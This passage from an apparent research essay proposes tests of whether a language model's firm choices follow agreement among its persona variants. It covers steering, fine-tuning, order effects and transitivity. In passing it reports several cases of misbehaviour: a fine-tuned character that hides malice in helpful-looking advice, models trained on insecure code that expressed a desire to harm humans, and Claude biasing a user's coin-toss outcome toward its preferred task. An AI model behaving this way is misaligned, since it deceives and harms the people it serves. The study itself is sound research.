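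Lu and colleagues built suitable vectors by averaging the model's activations for each role. They used its answers to 240 questions, such as how it viewed people who take credit for others' work, and kept only answers in which another language model judged that it had adopted the role well enough. Their steering experiments used only the direction between the Assistant and the average role, so using individual role vectors to produce variants for a preference test is still a proposal.

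Those experiments also show how steering can mislead. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B that it was a debugger and asked its name, it answered "Qwen". When they steered it away from the Assistant, it became Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience, and when they steered it further, it called itself C-17 and talked about praying to the god of the code. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 27B also became mystical and theatrical under strong steering. Weak steering may therefore leave the Assistant in place, while strong steering may produce a mystical persona whatever the intended role. Experimenters should use separate questions to choose the steering strength before they measure any preferences.

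### Characters in the weights

Fine-tuning, like steering, lets the variant and the unconditioned model receive the same text. Gilg and colleagues tested eleven fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had released, including sarcastic, poetic and loving characters and one that hides malice in helpful-looking advice. The malicious character's utilities correlated at −0.14 with those of the original model, almost the same as for the evil prompt in Gemma. A probe trained on the original model predicted each character's utilities better than the original model's utilities did.

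In a second experiment, Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B on 1,485 examples to produce a sadist. It picked the harmful task in 78% of choices and scored within about a point of the original model on tests of knowledge and mathematics. But the Assistant's probe was almost useless on the sadist (a correlation of −0.10), as was the sadist's probe on the Assistant (0.05). Fine-tuning may have given the model a new set of preferences instead of bringing out an existing one. The successful transfers between prompted personas were in Gemma, so the different result might also come from the change of model.

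Unanimity structure is about the value systems that a model can already express. If fine-tuning has created the sadist's values from scratch, the sadist's disagreement is no reason for the original model to be undecided. Marks and colleagues discuss a view on which fine-tuning would rarely create values from scratch, because each training example is evidence about who is speaking, and fine-tuning gives more weight to characters from pre-training who would have produced such examples. They think the strict version of this view is probably too strong.

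Fine-tuning can also change more than the experimenter intended. Marks and colleagues describe cases in which models trained to write insecure code began to express a desire to harm humans. They argue that someone who deliberately writes insecure code is more likely to be malicious, so the training selects a malicious character along with the coding habit.

An experimenter with enough resources could produce the same character by all three methods. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that prompts and training can shift a model's character through the same internal directions, so the three versions should have largely the same preferences. If their preferences differed on a pair of options, the experimenter would have reason to suspect that the method had caused the preference.

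### Is the unconditioned model a blend or one more persona?

The core check compares these variants with the unconditioned model, so how to interpret the result depends on what that model is. If it is a blend of many characters, it might lack a clear preference where they disagree. But if it is one more character with its own ranking, a disagreement between a slacker and a mathematician is no reason to expect it to lack one.

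Lu and colleagues' results give some support to the blend. They found the main directions along which their roles' activations differ and measured the Assistant's position on the top ten. On nine of them, the Assistant was well inside the roles' range, at 0.27 to 0.50 of the range from the nearer end, where 0.50 is the middle. An average of many characters would probably fall there too. When they steered base models, which have had only pre-training, towards the Assistant, the models increasingly described themselves in supportive, professional roles such as therapist and consultant. The Assistant therefore seems to draw on several human types that the model learned during pre-training.

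On the first and most important direction, however, the Assistant was only 0.03 from the end of the range, closer than an even average of all the roles would be. If the Assistant is a blend, it must consist mainly of roles that resemble it, such as consultants and reviewers, with little from the bards and ghosts at the other end. Its firm choices might then depend on agreement among the roles that resemble it, regardless of what the roles at the other end prefer.

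Marks and colleagues favour the other reading, in which later training selects and refines one particular character. Gilg and colleagues' results fit this well. When they applied a probe trained on one persona to another persona's activations, its errors were biased towards the persona it was trained on. After they accounted for this bias, the predictions resembled the Assistant's preferences no more than those of several other personas, and resembled the mathematician's slightly more. If every persona were a thin layer over the Assistant, or the Assistant were the centre of them all, the predictions should have resembled the Assistant's preferences more than those of the other personas.

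For preferences, the evidence that the Assistant is one more persona is stronger, because Gilg and colleagues measured choices, while Lu and colleagues measured activations during open-ended answers. But both readings could be true, since an Assistant assembled from several characters could still have a complete ranking of its own.

An experimenter also has to keep the Assistant out of the set of variants. Gilg and colleagues found that Gemma's utilities with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." correlated at 0.975 with its utilities without a prompt. If this prompt were one of the variants, the unconditioned model would be practically one of them too, so it would be firm on nearly every pair where they all firmly agreed, and half of the agreement check would be uninformative.

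The Assistant's traits can also affect the other variants without the experimenter noticing. Marks and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tossed a coin to choose Claude's task. Heads meant working out a dice probability, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. Claude continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, even though it was writing the user's words. Across 50 versions of the test, it generally favoured the result that led to its preferred task, while its base model usually stayed near 50%. One explanation they offer is persona leakage, in which the Assistant's traits become more common in everything the model writes, perhaps including its other personas.

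Gilg and colleagues' slacker may be an example. Its prompt mentions only a dislike of effort, but its three lowest-ranked tasks were all harmful requests, as were the Assistant's. If the Assistant's preferences leak into every variant, the variants will agree with one another and with the unconditioned model wherever the Assistant has a strong preference. This would look like unanimity, but the variants would be reproducing the Assistant's preferences, and the firmness of those preferences would not depend on the variants' agreement. An experimenter could test for this by obtaining the same characters from the model's base version, which has no trained Assistant to leak, and checking whether they still agree on the same pairs.

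Even without a persona prompt, the model may not answer every question as the same character. Lu and colleagues found that models drifted away from the Assistant in emotional conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, and that the latest user message strongly predicted a model's position along the Assistant direction. A question about a death or about AI consciousness might therefore reach a slightly different character than a question about money and cars. Starting a new conversation for each question prevents drift from building up, but the question itself can still shift the model. With an open-weight model, an experimenter can measure the model's position along the Assistant direction on every test pair and check whether the undecided pairs are the ones where it has moved away from the Assistant.

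## Does the model decide only where all variants agree?

The core check compares the choices of a set of conditioned variants with those of the unconditioned model on each pair of options. If the unconditioned model has unanimity structure over that set of variants, it should choose decisively where they agree and stay undecided where they conflict. No published study appears to have run this check on a language model, so the protocol below is a proposal, although researchers have used most of its parts separately.

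### The protocol

1. Fix the options, the pairs, the variants, the threshold and the analysis before collecting any answers, and publish the plan.
2. Put every pair to the unconditioned model and to every variant, starting a new conversation for each trial and running half the trials in each order.
3. Call a pair agreed if every variant reaches the threshold for the same option. Call it disputed if at least one variant reaches the threshold for x and another reaches it for y. Call every other pair unclear.
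4. Record which option, if either, the unconditioned model chooses decisively.
5. Count how many agreed, unclear and disputed pairs the model decides.

Chawla and colleagues' procedure is a good template for step 2. They varied the wording of the question and the order of the options, and they replaced the labels "A" and "B" with random letters so that a habit of answering "A" could not be mistaken for a preference. They discarded answers that named neither option, but in this check the experimenter should count them, because refusals may cluster on the pairs where values conflict.

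Step 3 needs the "unclear" group because the unanimity rule allows some value systems to be indifferent, as long as at least one favours the choice and none opposes it. If five variants firmly pick x and the sixth picks it 60% of the time, the sixth may be indifferent or may lean slightly either way. The model can decide such a pair without clearly breaking the rule.

Suppose an experimenter tests 400 pairs on six variants and the unconditioned model, with 20 trials each and a threshold of 18. The numbers in this table are invented.

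| Variants' choices | Model decides | Model is undecided | Total | Share decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 72 | 8 | 80 | 90% |
| Unclear | 54 | 66 | 120 | 45% |
| Disputed | 30 | 170 | 200 | 15% |

The rule fails on 30 pairs that the model decides although the variants disagree, and on 8 pairs that it leaves undecided although the variants agree.

When the model decides without agreement, it firmly prefers an option that one of the value systems firmly rejects, which is direct evidence against unanimity over this set. A model with its own ranking would do this often. A model that averages the value systems would do it whenever the majority's preference is strong enough to outweigh the dissenting system's.

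Agreement without a decision is easier to explain away. The model may have another value system that dissents and that the experimenter did not include. It is more serious if the model firmly picks the option that every variant rejects, since no average or mixture of the variants could produce that choice. (In the invented data, all 72 decisions on agreed pairs go the variants' way.)

An experimenter can make either failure disappear by changing the set of variants. Adding a variant can break agreement on a pair but can never create it. With enough variants, no pair is agreed, so agreement without a decision becomes impossible. If the set has only one variant, no pair is disputed, and the model can't decide a pair on which variants disagree. This is the main reason to fix the set before seeing any answers.

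### What twenty trials can miss

Sampling error makes agreement look rarer than it is. If a variant has a 0.95 probability of choosing an option, it chooses that option in at least 18 of 20 trials about 92% of the time. All six variants do so only about 62% of the time (0.9245⁶). An experimenter who requires at least 18 of 20 from every variant would therefore miss about 38% of the pairs on which all six have a true rate of 0.95.

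If every agreed pair in the invented table has true rates of 0.95, then the 80 observed agreements imply about 128 real ones, and the other 48 are in the "unclear" row. If the unconditioned model's own true rate is also 0.95, it would decide about 44 of those 48, which would account for most of the 54 decisions in that row. It would also be undecided on about 6 of the 80 pairs in the "agreed" row by chance alone, so the 8 observed failures there are not evidence against the rule.

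The opposite error can also occur. A model that picks x with a true probability of 0.8 is undecided by the 0.9 standard, but it will pick x at least 18 times out of 20 about 21% of the time. If most disputed pairs had true rates near 0.8, sampling error alone could produce more than 30 false decisions among 200 pairs.

More trials reduce both errors, as the next table shows for a threshold of 90%.

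| Trials per pair | One variant with a true rate of 0.95 passes | All six pass | A true rate of 0.8 passes by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92% | 62% | 21% |
| 100 | 99% | 93% | 0.6% |

With 400 pairs and seven conditions (six variants and the unconditioned model), 20 trials of each pair in each condition require 56,000 answers, and 100 trials require 280,000. The experimenter can collect fewer answers by running 20 trials on every pair and then 100 new trials on only the pairs that matter most, such as the 30 apparent failures. Those pairs should be judged on the new trials alone, because some were selected by chance in the first 20. With an open-weight model, the experimenter can calculate the choice probabilities from the logits for the two labels instead of sampling repeatedly.

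The threshold needs a margin because many pairs near it will change category from one run to the next. At 20 trials, a variant whose true rate is exactly 0.9 passes about two times in three. An experimenter can report the results at several thresholds, such as 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, provided the plan names them all. A pattern that appears at only one threshold is probably a result of where that threshold was set.

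Thousands of answers from six variants are still evidence about only six variants, which is another reason not to trust a large number of trials too much. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) tested whether models favour text from their own model by re-analysing an experiment in which five language models chose between a description written by a person and one written by a model. An analysis of the individual answers found a highly significant effect (z = 3.9), even though it allowed for correlations between answers about the same item. But the choice rates for different combinations of writer and chooser varied about four times as much as random sampling would predict, and a test that treated each combination as one observation found no clear effect (p = 0.14).

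### Random splits and order effects

A choice probability of 0.5 can mean that the model splits its answers evenly in each order, or that it always picks whichever option comes first. GPT-4o always picked the first option when choosing between the car and the $3,000.

Models often choose by the order of the options. In the 27 runs where Żatuchin could tell which position a model had chosen, the order decided a median of 40% of the items, ranging from 8% to 84%. Llama 3.1 70B picked the first description 92% of the time in one run, while GPT-3.5 picked the second about nine times in ten in another. Two runs of the same comparison could also differ within a day, with GPT-3.5 picking the first option 11% of the time in one and 49% in the other.

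Averaging over the two orders removes the direction of this bias but not its effect on firmness. Let s be the log-odds with which a model prefers x to y, and b the boost that an option gets from coming first. A standard formula, which *DIAL* (2026) uses to correct language models that judge other models' answers, adds the boost in one order and subtracts it in the other:

P(x,y) when x comes first = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s + b)))

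P(x,y) when x comes second = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − b))).

If s = 3, the model would pick x 95% of the time without any order effect. With an order effect of b = 3, it picks x 99.8% of the time when x comes first and 50% when x comes second. The average is 75%, so a pair with a firm preference looks undecided. To recover s, the experimenter can average the log-odds from the two orders instead of the probabilities. This requires more trials, because the estimated log-odds are infinite when a model gives the same answer every time. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the count of each answer.

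The correction works only if b is roughly the same for all the pairs it is applied to, and Żatuchin's data suggest that it may vary. When Llama 3.1 70B judged its own product descriptions, the order decided 72% of the items, compared with 26% for descriptions by other models. A persona could change the order effect in the same way. If one variant nearly always picks the first option, it will be undecided on almost every pair and will remove almost all measured agreement, whatever its values are. The experimenter should therefore estimate b separately for each variant and interleave the variants' trials in case b drifts over time.

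Żatuchin also recalculated the results without the items that order had decided. That was a sensible check for a study of which text a model prefers, but here it would discard evidence. A model with no preference between two options may well choose by their order, so these are some of the pairs on which the unanimity rule predicts indecision. It is better to keep them and report how many of the undecided pairs follow the order and how many split at random. Neither pattern alone is evidence for unanimity. A constant boost of b = 1 has little effect on a pair with s = 4 but decides most trials when s is near zero, so a single-utility model will also follow the order mainly on close pairs.

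### One noisy utility can produce the same table

Even with perfect measurement, the falling percentages in the invented table (90%, 45%, 15%) would not establish unanimity structure, because pairs with a large utility gap are easier to decide and personas are also more likely to agree on them.

Suppose the unconditioned model has a single utility function, and each persona shifts its log-odds on a pair by up to 1.5 in either direction. Count a choice as decisive if its probability is at least 0.9, which corresponds to log-odds of 2.2. On a pair with log-odds of 4, the variants range from 2.5 to 5.5, so they and the unconditioned model are all decisive. On a pair with log-odds of 0.5, the variants range from −1 to 2. None is decisive, some favour one option and some the other, and the unconditioned model picks its preferred option 62% of the time. The model is decisive on the pair where the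 variants agree and undecided on the pair where they disagree, even though its choices don't depend on theirs.

Several studies have found correlations of this kind that a unanimity rule is unlikely to explain. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), three small models scored educational assessments and reported how confident they were. All three were less confident where human raters had given different scores. Claude Haiku's average confidence, for example, was 0.91 where the raters were unanimous and 0.83 where they were split. This is presumably because some answers are harder to score, for people and models alike, and not because Haiku consulted an internal copy of each rater. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) similarly found that disagreement among 31 personas about an item was a usable measure of its difficulty.

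The remedy is to compare pairs that have the same average gap. For each pair, the experimenter converts every variant's choice probability to log-odds and averages them:

G = (1/K) × Σ ln(P_k / (1 − P_k)),

where K is the number of variants. The question is then whether the model is less decisive on disputed pairs than on agreed pairs with the same G. Two invented pairs show how the predictions separate.

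| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the six variants | All 2.5 | Five at 3.6, one at −3.0 |
| Average gap, G | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Softmax on the average | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Unanimity rule | Decisive | Not decisive |

A model that averages its value systems treats the two pairs alike. If the unconditioned model is decisive on pairs like the first and undecided on pairs like the second, averaging can't explain its choices. A persona mixture could still explain them, so the experimenter would next need to check whether one fixed set of weights predicts the choice probabilities across all the disputed pairs.

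Averaging the variants equally may bias the test against the single-utility explanation, since training could have given some value systems more weight than others. If the model relies mostly on the third variant, two pairs with the same G can have very different gaps under the model's own weighting. The experimenter can correct for this by using some of the pairs to find the weights that best predict the unconditioned model's log-odds, then matching the remaining pairs on the average computed with those weights.

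Noise in G also makes disagreement seem to matter even if it doesn't, because among pairs with the same measured gap, the agreed ones will tend to have larger true gaps. The experimenter can estimate the size of this false effect by simulating a single-utility model with the same number of trials and running the whole analysis on the simulated answers. The effect in the real data has to be clearly larger than the simulated one.

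### When comparison itself is hard

Gap matching does not rule out one single-utility explanation, which is that some pairs may be hard to compare even though the difference in value is large. Shubatt and Yang studied this in people in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024). One phone plan might cost $11 a month and $3.45 per gigabyte, and another $10.95 a month and $4.45 per gigabyte. The first is better for nearly everyone. A third plan at $32 a month and $1.60 per gigabyte is much harder to compare with either, because the buyer has to weigh a higher fixed fee against cheaper data.

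In their theory, a comparison gets easier as the difference in value grows and harder as the options become less alike. They tested it on choices between goods with several attributes, between lotteries, and between payments at different times. When people faced the same problem again, they were 15 percentage points more likely to choose inconsistently on the problems with the most severe tradeoffs than on those with the mildest. Neither closeness in value nor differences between people could fully explain this gap.

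The theory belongs to a family that He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, characterised mathematically. In these models the choice probability depends on the utility gap divided by a distance between the options. Using the normal curve as an example,

P(x,y) = Φ( (u(x) − u(y)) / d(x,y) ).

With a gap of 2 and a distance of 1, the model picks x with probability 0.98. Increasing the distance to 2 lowers the probability to 0.84, which is below the threshold, even though there is still only one utility function.

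This rival explanation is serious because personas should also disagree when tradeoffs are severe. If one persona cares most about fixed fees and another about the price of data, they will agree on the first two phone plans and may disagree about the third. An experimenter who matches pairs on the average gap and finds that disagreement lowers decisiveness might only have shown that language models, like people, are less decisive when tradeoffs are severe.

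The best available answer is to measure the distance between the options as well. An experimenter who builds the options from attributes with known amounts, as in the phone plans, can match pairs on this distance as well as on their gap. It then helps to include tradeoffs on which all the variants agree, perhaps because every persona values a large saving more than a small delay. The model should hesitate over these tradeoffs too if comparison difficulty explains its hesitation, but choose firmly if it follows the unanimity rule.

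### Which variants belong in the set?

For almost any pair of options, someone can write a persona prompt that reverses the model's usual choice. A model that decided only where every possible persona agreed would therefore decide almost nothing. A claim of unanimity structure is meaningful only for a limited set of variants, and the test result depends heavily on which variants the experimenter picks.

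If the utilities of six personas follow a joint normal distribution and all correlate with one another at 0.5, the personas will all put a random pair of tasks in the same order with probability 2/7, or 29%. Adding one unrelated persona halves this to 14%, and adding one that exactly reverses any of the six reduces it to zero. Gilg and colleagues' contrarian persona is prompted to want the task that nobody else would choose. With such a persona in the set, the model will almost certainly fail the test by deciding where the personas disagree, and the experimenter will learn little except that the model isn't a contrarian.

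Near-copies of the Assistant cause the opposite problem. With a "helpful assistant" prompt, Gemma puts about 93% of random pairs in the same order as it does with no prompt. Six variants like that would agree on nearly everything the Assistant decides, so the model would pass the check whether or not it had unanimity structure.

Gilg and colleagues chose personas to avoid near-copies. They measured 15 personas and the unprompted Assistant on the same 500 tasks, grouped the personas by their utilities and took one from each group. They treated personas that correlated above 0.75 as redundant, so they kept an AI character called Aura but dropped a poet that correlated with it at 0.79. Even two personas at that cut-off would put 77% of task pairs in the same order. But the aim was to find out whether a probe works across very different personas, so more variety was better. A unanimity test needs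 enough variety to produce disputed pairs and enough similarity to produce agreed ones.

A fairer method is to start from a theory of where the model's values come from and sample from it. If the theory is that the Assistant combines many helpful human roles, the experimenter could list such roles, draw ten at random and preregister them. The list should be based on something other than the model's choices, such as each role's position along the Assistant direction. A sadist would be outside that list, so the Assistant's refusal to share the sadist's tastes would no longer count against the theory, though the theory would also be narrower.

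Adding variants doesn't necessarily make the test harder. If a new variant's utility is a positively weighted sum of the others', it will agree with them on every pair where they all agree, because an option with higher utility on every function also has a higher weighted sum. For this reason, *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), a theoretical study of group decisions, can assume that each agent's set of utility functions contains every weighted average of its members. A "moderate" persona between a progressive and a conservative one may therefore add trials and sampling error without testing anything new. The experimenter can check for such variants by fitting each persona's utilities as a positively weighted sum of the others'. If the fit is nearly perfect, the persona is redundant.

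Disputed pairs are those on which the model's own variants conflict, and surveys of people can't replace the work of finding them. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found only low correlations between how much models' answers varied across personas and how much people disagreed about the same scenarios.

The experimenter should hold back some personas, for example by using ten from the list to define the agreed and disputed pairs and then testing ten more from the same list. If the first ten were a good sample of the model's value systems, the new ones should rarely reverse the model's firm choices and should reverse more of the undecided ones, even after gap matching. If they reverse both equally often, the apparent structure came from the first ten personas and not from the model.

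### Placebo sets

A placebo set goes through the same analysis as the real one but has no particular connection to the model's value systems. If the placebo set predicts the model's indecision just as well, the real set adds no predictive power.

The simplest placebo uses shuffled labels. Among pairs with the same average gap, the experimenter randomly reassigns the labels "agreed" and "disputed", recalculates the difference in decisiveness, and repeats this several thousand times. If the real difference is larger than 99% of the shuffled ones, it is unlikely to be due to chance. Comparison difficulty could still explain it, because shuffling also breaks any link between difficulty and the labels.

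Another model's personas make a stricter placebo. The experimenter gives the same persona prompts to several models and tests whether each model's indecision follows disagreement among its own variants more closely than disagreement among the other models' variants. If the pairs are hard to compare for every model, both kinds of disagreement should predict indecision equally well. Żatuchin's study of whether models favour their own text provides a suitable exact test. Żatuchin recalculated the result for all 120 ways of matching five choosing models to five writing models. For product descriptions, 29 of the 120 matchings produced an effect at least as large as the true matching did, so p = 0.24.

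For the unanimity check, the experimenter would match models to sets of variants in the same way. The lowest possible p-value is 1/120, or 0.008, with five models and 1/24, just under 0.05, with four. With three it is 1/6, so no result could be significant. Extra models also help more than extra trials. In Żatuchin's calculations, going from 200 to 3,000 trials per combination raised the chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 from 66% to 85%. Going from five models to eight had the same effect with only 200 trials. The figures for a unanimity check would differ, but the same logic applies wherever some of the variation doesn't shrink with more trials.

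This placebo is conservative because most language models learn from similar text, so a progressive persona probably has similar values in all of them. If a model's own variants predict its indecision better than other models' variants do, that is good evidence of a real connection. Equal accuracy would not rule out a real connection, because it could be common to all the models.

Random steering directions can replace the personas. Gilg and colleagues found that steering Gemma with a random direction had no effect on its choices, at a strength where their preference vector controlled them almost completely. Variants made this way should therefore behave almost like the unconditioned model, and they show how good the results look when the variants carry no values. Much stronger random steering should start to change the model's choices, probably on the closest pairs first, so noise alone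 would produce disagreement concentrated where the model is undecided. Real personas have to do better than this on pairs with equal gaps.

### Data that already exist

Some of the data for a first attempt are already available. Gilg and colleagues have separate utilities for six personas, and in another experiment they asked Gemma, without a persona prompt, to choose between 100 tasks in pairs. They covered all 4,950 pairs, with five trials in each order. An experimenter could use the personas' utilities to sort these pairs into agreed and disputed, count the pairs in each group that the unprompted model decides in at least 9 of 10 trials, and then match the groups on the average gap.

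The strict rule would almost certainly fail with all six personas. If their rankings were unrelated, they would order only about 155 of the 4,950 pairs the same way. The real number is probably higher, since most of the correlations are weakly positive, but the rule would still require the Assistant to be undecided on most of the other pairs. That is hard to believe when the tasks span its whole range of utilities. For example, it ranks harmful requests at the very bottom, while the evil persona prefers them. The firm choices that Mazeika and colleagues found in larger models are also evidence against the rule, because a model can't follow it if it decides more pairs than its value systems agree on.

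A more useful analysis would exclude the evil and contrarian personas and test whether disagreement among the other four makes the Assistant less decisive at a given gap. Excluding those two would raise the number of agreed pairs to about 620, even if the remaining four rankings were unrelated. Because the personas' utilities are already public, readers could suspect that the four were chosen to produce a positive result, so such a result would need a new test with preregistered personas.

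The existing data are also limited because Gilg and colleagues fitted a utility function to each persona, which assumes that the persona ranks every task. An experimenter would have to infer most of the personas' choices from these rankings instead of observing them, and could not tell a persona that firmly disagrees from one with no settled preference. Asking each persona about the same 4,950 pairs, ten times per pair, would take 297,000 short answers from a model that anyone can download.

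Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a design even closer to the check in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*. They generated 10,000 dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups, and gave them to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with no persona and with each of 14 personas. The personas came in opposing pairs, such as conservative and progressive, or religious and non-religious.

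They reported average effects rather than choices on individual dilemmas. For each of nine attributes, such as age or social status, they calculated how much it changed the chance that the model would save a group. Without a persona, GPT-4o tended to save people of higher status. The conservative persona did the same, and the progressive persona did the reverse. So the unprompted model leans one way on a question where its personas disagree. Whether this lean is strong enough to break the unanimity rule depends on the model's choice probabilities in individual dilemmas, which average effects don't show. The original answers would allow a rough check if similar dilemmas were treated as repeated trials. But all three models are now old, and the dilemmas would be easy to rerun on current ones.

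## Are the decisive choices transitive?

If a model decisively picks x over y and y over z, it should also decisively pick x over z. An experimenter can check this on the unconditioned model, without producing any variants. A model that follows the unanimity rule has to pass. If every utility function ranks x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, then every function ranks x at least as high as z. Any function that ranks x strictly above y also ranks it strictly above z. But a model with one noisy utility function should also pass, so the check is mainly useful for ruling explanations out.

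### What two firm choices imply about a third

Suppose a model picks x over y and y over z, each with probability 0.9. Under softmax, the odds multiply, so odds of 9 to 1 on each choice imply odds of 81 to 1 for x over z, a probability of 81/82, or about 0.99. Raising either probability above 0.9 raises the predicted probability further.

A persona mixture guarantees less. At most 10% of its answers come from rankings with y above x, and at most 10% from rankings with z above y. The other 80% or more come from rankings with x above y and y above z. For two links at a threshold t, the guarantee is

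P(x,z) ≥ 1 − 2(1 − t) = 2t − 1.

How the dissenting personas rank the options determines whether the probability falls that low. Suppose eight of ten equally likely personas rank them x, y, z. If the other two rank them y, z, x and z, x, y, both put z above x, and the model picks x over z with probability 0.8. If the other two instead rank them y, x, z and x, z, y, all ten personas put x above z, and the probability is 1. In both cases, the model picks x over y with probability 0.9 and y over z with probability 0.9.

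The next table shows which explanations could produce four possible results when both links are exactly 0.9.

| P(x,z) | Softmax | Thurstonian | Persona mixture | Unanimity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.93 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.85 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 0.70 | No | No | No | No |

Unanimity and softmax noise both require a decisive choice, so passing the check does not distinguish them, and failing it counts against both. A result of 0.93 would count against softmax but would be weak evidence for unanimity, because a Thurstonian model with unequal noise could also produce it.

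Longer chains make a mixture easier to detect. If the model picks each option over the next with probability 0.9, a mixture guarantees only that it picks the first over the last with probability at least 1 − 0.1n after n links. With five links, that could be as low as half the time, while softmax predicts that the model will almost always pick the first option.

A cycle, in which the model also picks z over x decisively, would be more surprising because it would contradict all four explanations. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices in such a cycle, so under a mixture of rankings their probabilities average at most 2/3. By the same argument, a mixture needs at least ten options to produce a cycle in which every choice has probability 0.9.

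### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

Published tests usually cover all of a model's choices, including the undecided ones, so they need a definition of transitivity for probabilities. Ok and Tserenjigmid set out three. Each applies when P(x,y) and P(y,z) are both at least 1/2:

- **Weak stochastic transitivity:** P(x,z) is at least 1/2.
- **Moderate stochastic transitivity:** P(x,z) is at least as large as the smaller of P(x,y) and P(y,z).
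- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** P(x,z) is at least as large as the larger of P(x,y) and P(y,z).

Moderate transitivity is the form closest to the check on decisive choices. It requires the choice of x over z to be at least as firm as the weaker of two others, x over y and y over z. The choice of x over z therefore meets every threshold that both of the others meet, so a model with moderate transitivity will pass the check wherever the experimenter sets the threshold. Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that the converse nearly holds for choices between pairs.

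They also show that a model can fail at one threshold and pass at a higher one. In one of their examples, a person picks x over y with probability 0.8, y over z with probability 0.67 and z over x with probability 0.67. At a threshold of 0.6, these choices form a cycle. At 0.9, the person passes only because no decisive choices are left to form a chain. An experimenter should therefore report how many chains the check covered.

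Strong transitivity is a much stricter condition. Si (2026) explains in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that it holds exactly when each choice probability depends only on the two options' positions on a single scale. This is true of softmax but not of the Thurstonian model, which allows some options to have noisier utilities than others. If $1,100 beats $1,000 with probability 0.92, and $1,000 beats a holiday with probability 0.51, strong transitivity requires $1,100 to beat the holiday with probability at least 0.92, but the Thurstonian probability might be only 0.54 if the holiday's utility is very noisy.

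The unanimity rule doesn't imply even the weak form of transitivity. If value systems conflict over every pair among x, y and z, the model might pick x over y, y over z and z over x with probability 0.6 each. That is a weak cycle, but it doesn't break the rule because none of the choices is decisive.

### The triangle inequality

The argument that gave 2t − 1 works for links of any strength. Under any mixture of rankings,

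P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1.

This is the triangle inequality. Every mixture of rankings has to satisfy it for every ordered triple of options. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* states that with up to five options, if all the triples satisfy the inequality, some mixture fits the choices exactly. With six or more options, a mixture has to meet further conditions. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied the inequality to people's choices among five items, with 15 choices for each pair.

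Two examples from Si show that weak transitivity and the triangle inequality are different tests. If P(x,y), P(y,z) and P(x,z) are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the choices are weakly transitive, but no mixture of rankings can produce them because P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) is 1.2, which exceeds the limit of 1. If the probabilities are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, the choices are not weakly transitive, but an equal mixture of the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy produces them.

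A softmax model with one utility function also satisfies the triangle inequality. It is equivalent to adding independent random error to each utility and ranking the options by the results, so its choice probabilities are those of a mixture of rankings. The same is true of the Thurstonian model. A violation therefore counts against all three of unanimity's rivals, but not necessarily against unanimity. Suppose a language model chooses A over B with probability 0.99, B over C with probability 0.99, and A over C with probability 0.93. No mixture of rankings fits these probabilities, because 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.93 = 1.05, which exceeds the inequality's limit of 1, but the language model's choices are still decisive and transitive.

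### Five models compare moral wrongs

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on five models. They gave the models pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which act was morally worse. The descriptions covered seven kinds of wrongdoing, such as physical harm, disloyalty and disrespect for authority. One pair was a woman swerving her car to run over a squirrel and a coach's wife sponsoring a bake sale for the rival team.

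The researchers used six groups of seven descriptions, from the most severe to the mildest. For each group, they presented all 21 pairs in both orders and analysed the two orders separately, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. They read the probabilities that the model gave to the labels "1" and "2" as its first token, with reasoning switched off, instead of sampling answers.

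They compared each set with three standards. A set fits one ranking if the model picks the higher-ranked option at least half the time in every pair. It meets the 0.9 standard if the model does so at least 90% of the time in every pair. It fits a mixture if some weighting of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven options reproduces the choice probabilities for all 21 pairs.

| Model | Fits one ranking | Meets the 0.9 standard | Fits a mixture |
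|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All five | 36 of 60 (60%) | 8 of 60 (13%) | 13 of 60 (22%) |

The 60% is far above chance. If a model settled each of the 21 pairs by a coin flip, its choices would form a ranking only 0.24% of the time. But in 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking or the violations of transitivity. Grok ranked running over the squirrel as the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and the second least bad in the other.

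The 13% figure is not strong evidence against unanimity structure, because the 0.9 standard requires the model to decide every pair, and a model that follows the unanimity rule should leave some pairs undecided. In DeepSeek's results, nine sets fit one ranking and none met the 0.9 standard. These results are equally compatible with a mix of firm choices and undecided pairs and with a single ranking plus a lot of noise.

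The sets that don't fit one ranking are not clear evidence against unanimity either. Both of GPT-5.2's failures came from the same three descriptions: a staff member who interrupts the mayor's speech, a boy who tells a woman she looks like her bulldog, and a former general who says he would never buy an American product. DeepSeek's choices among the same three formed a cycle in both orders. The cycle would break the unanimity rule if these models were decisive on two of the three pairs, but not if they were undecided on all three.

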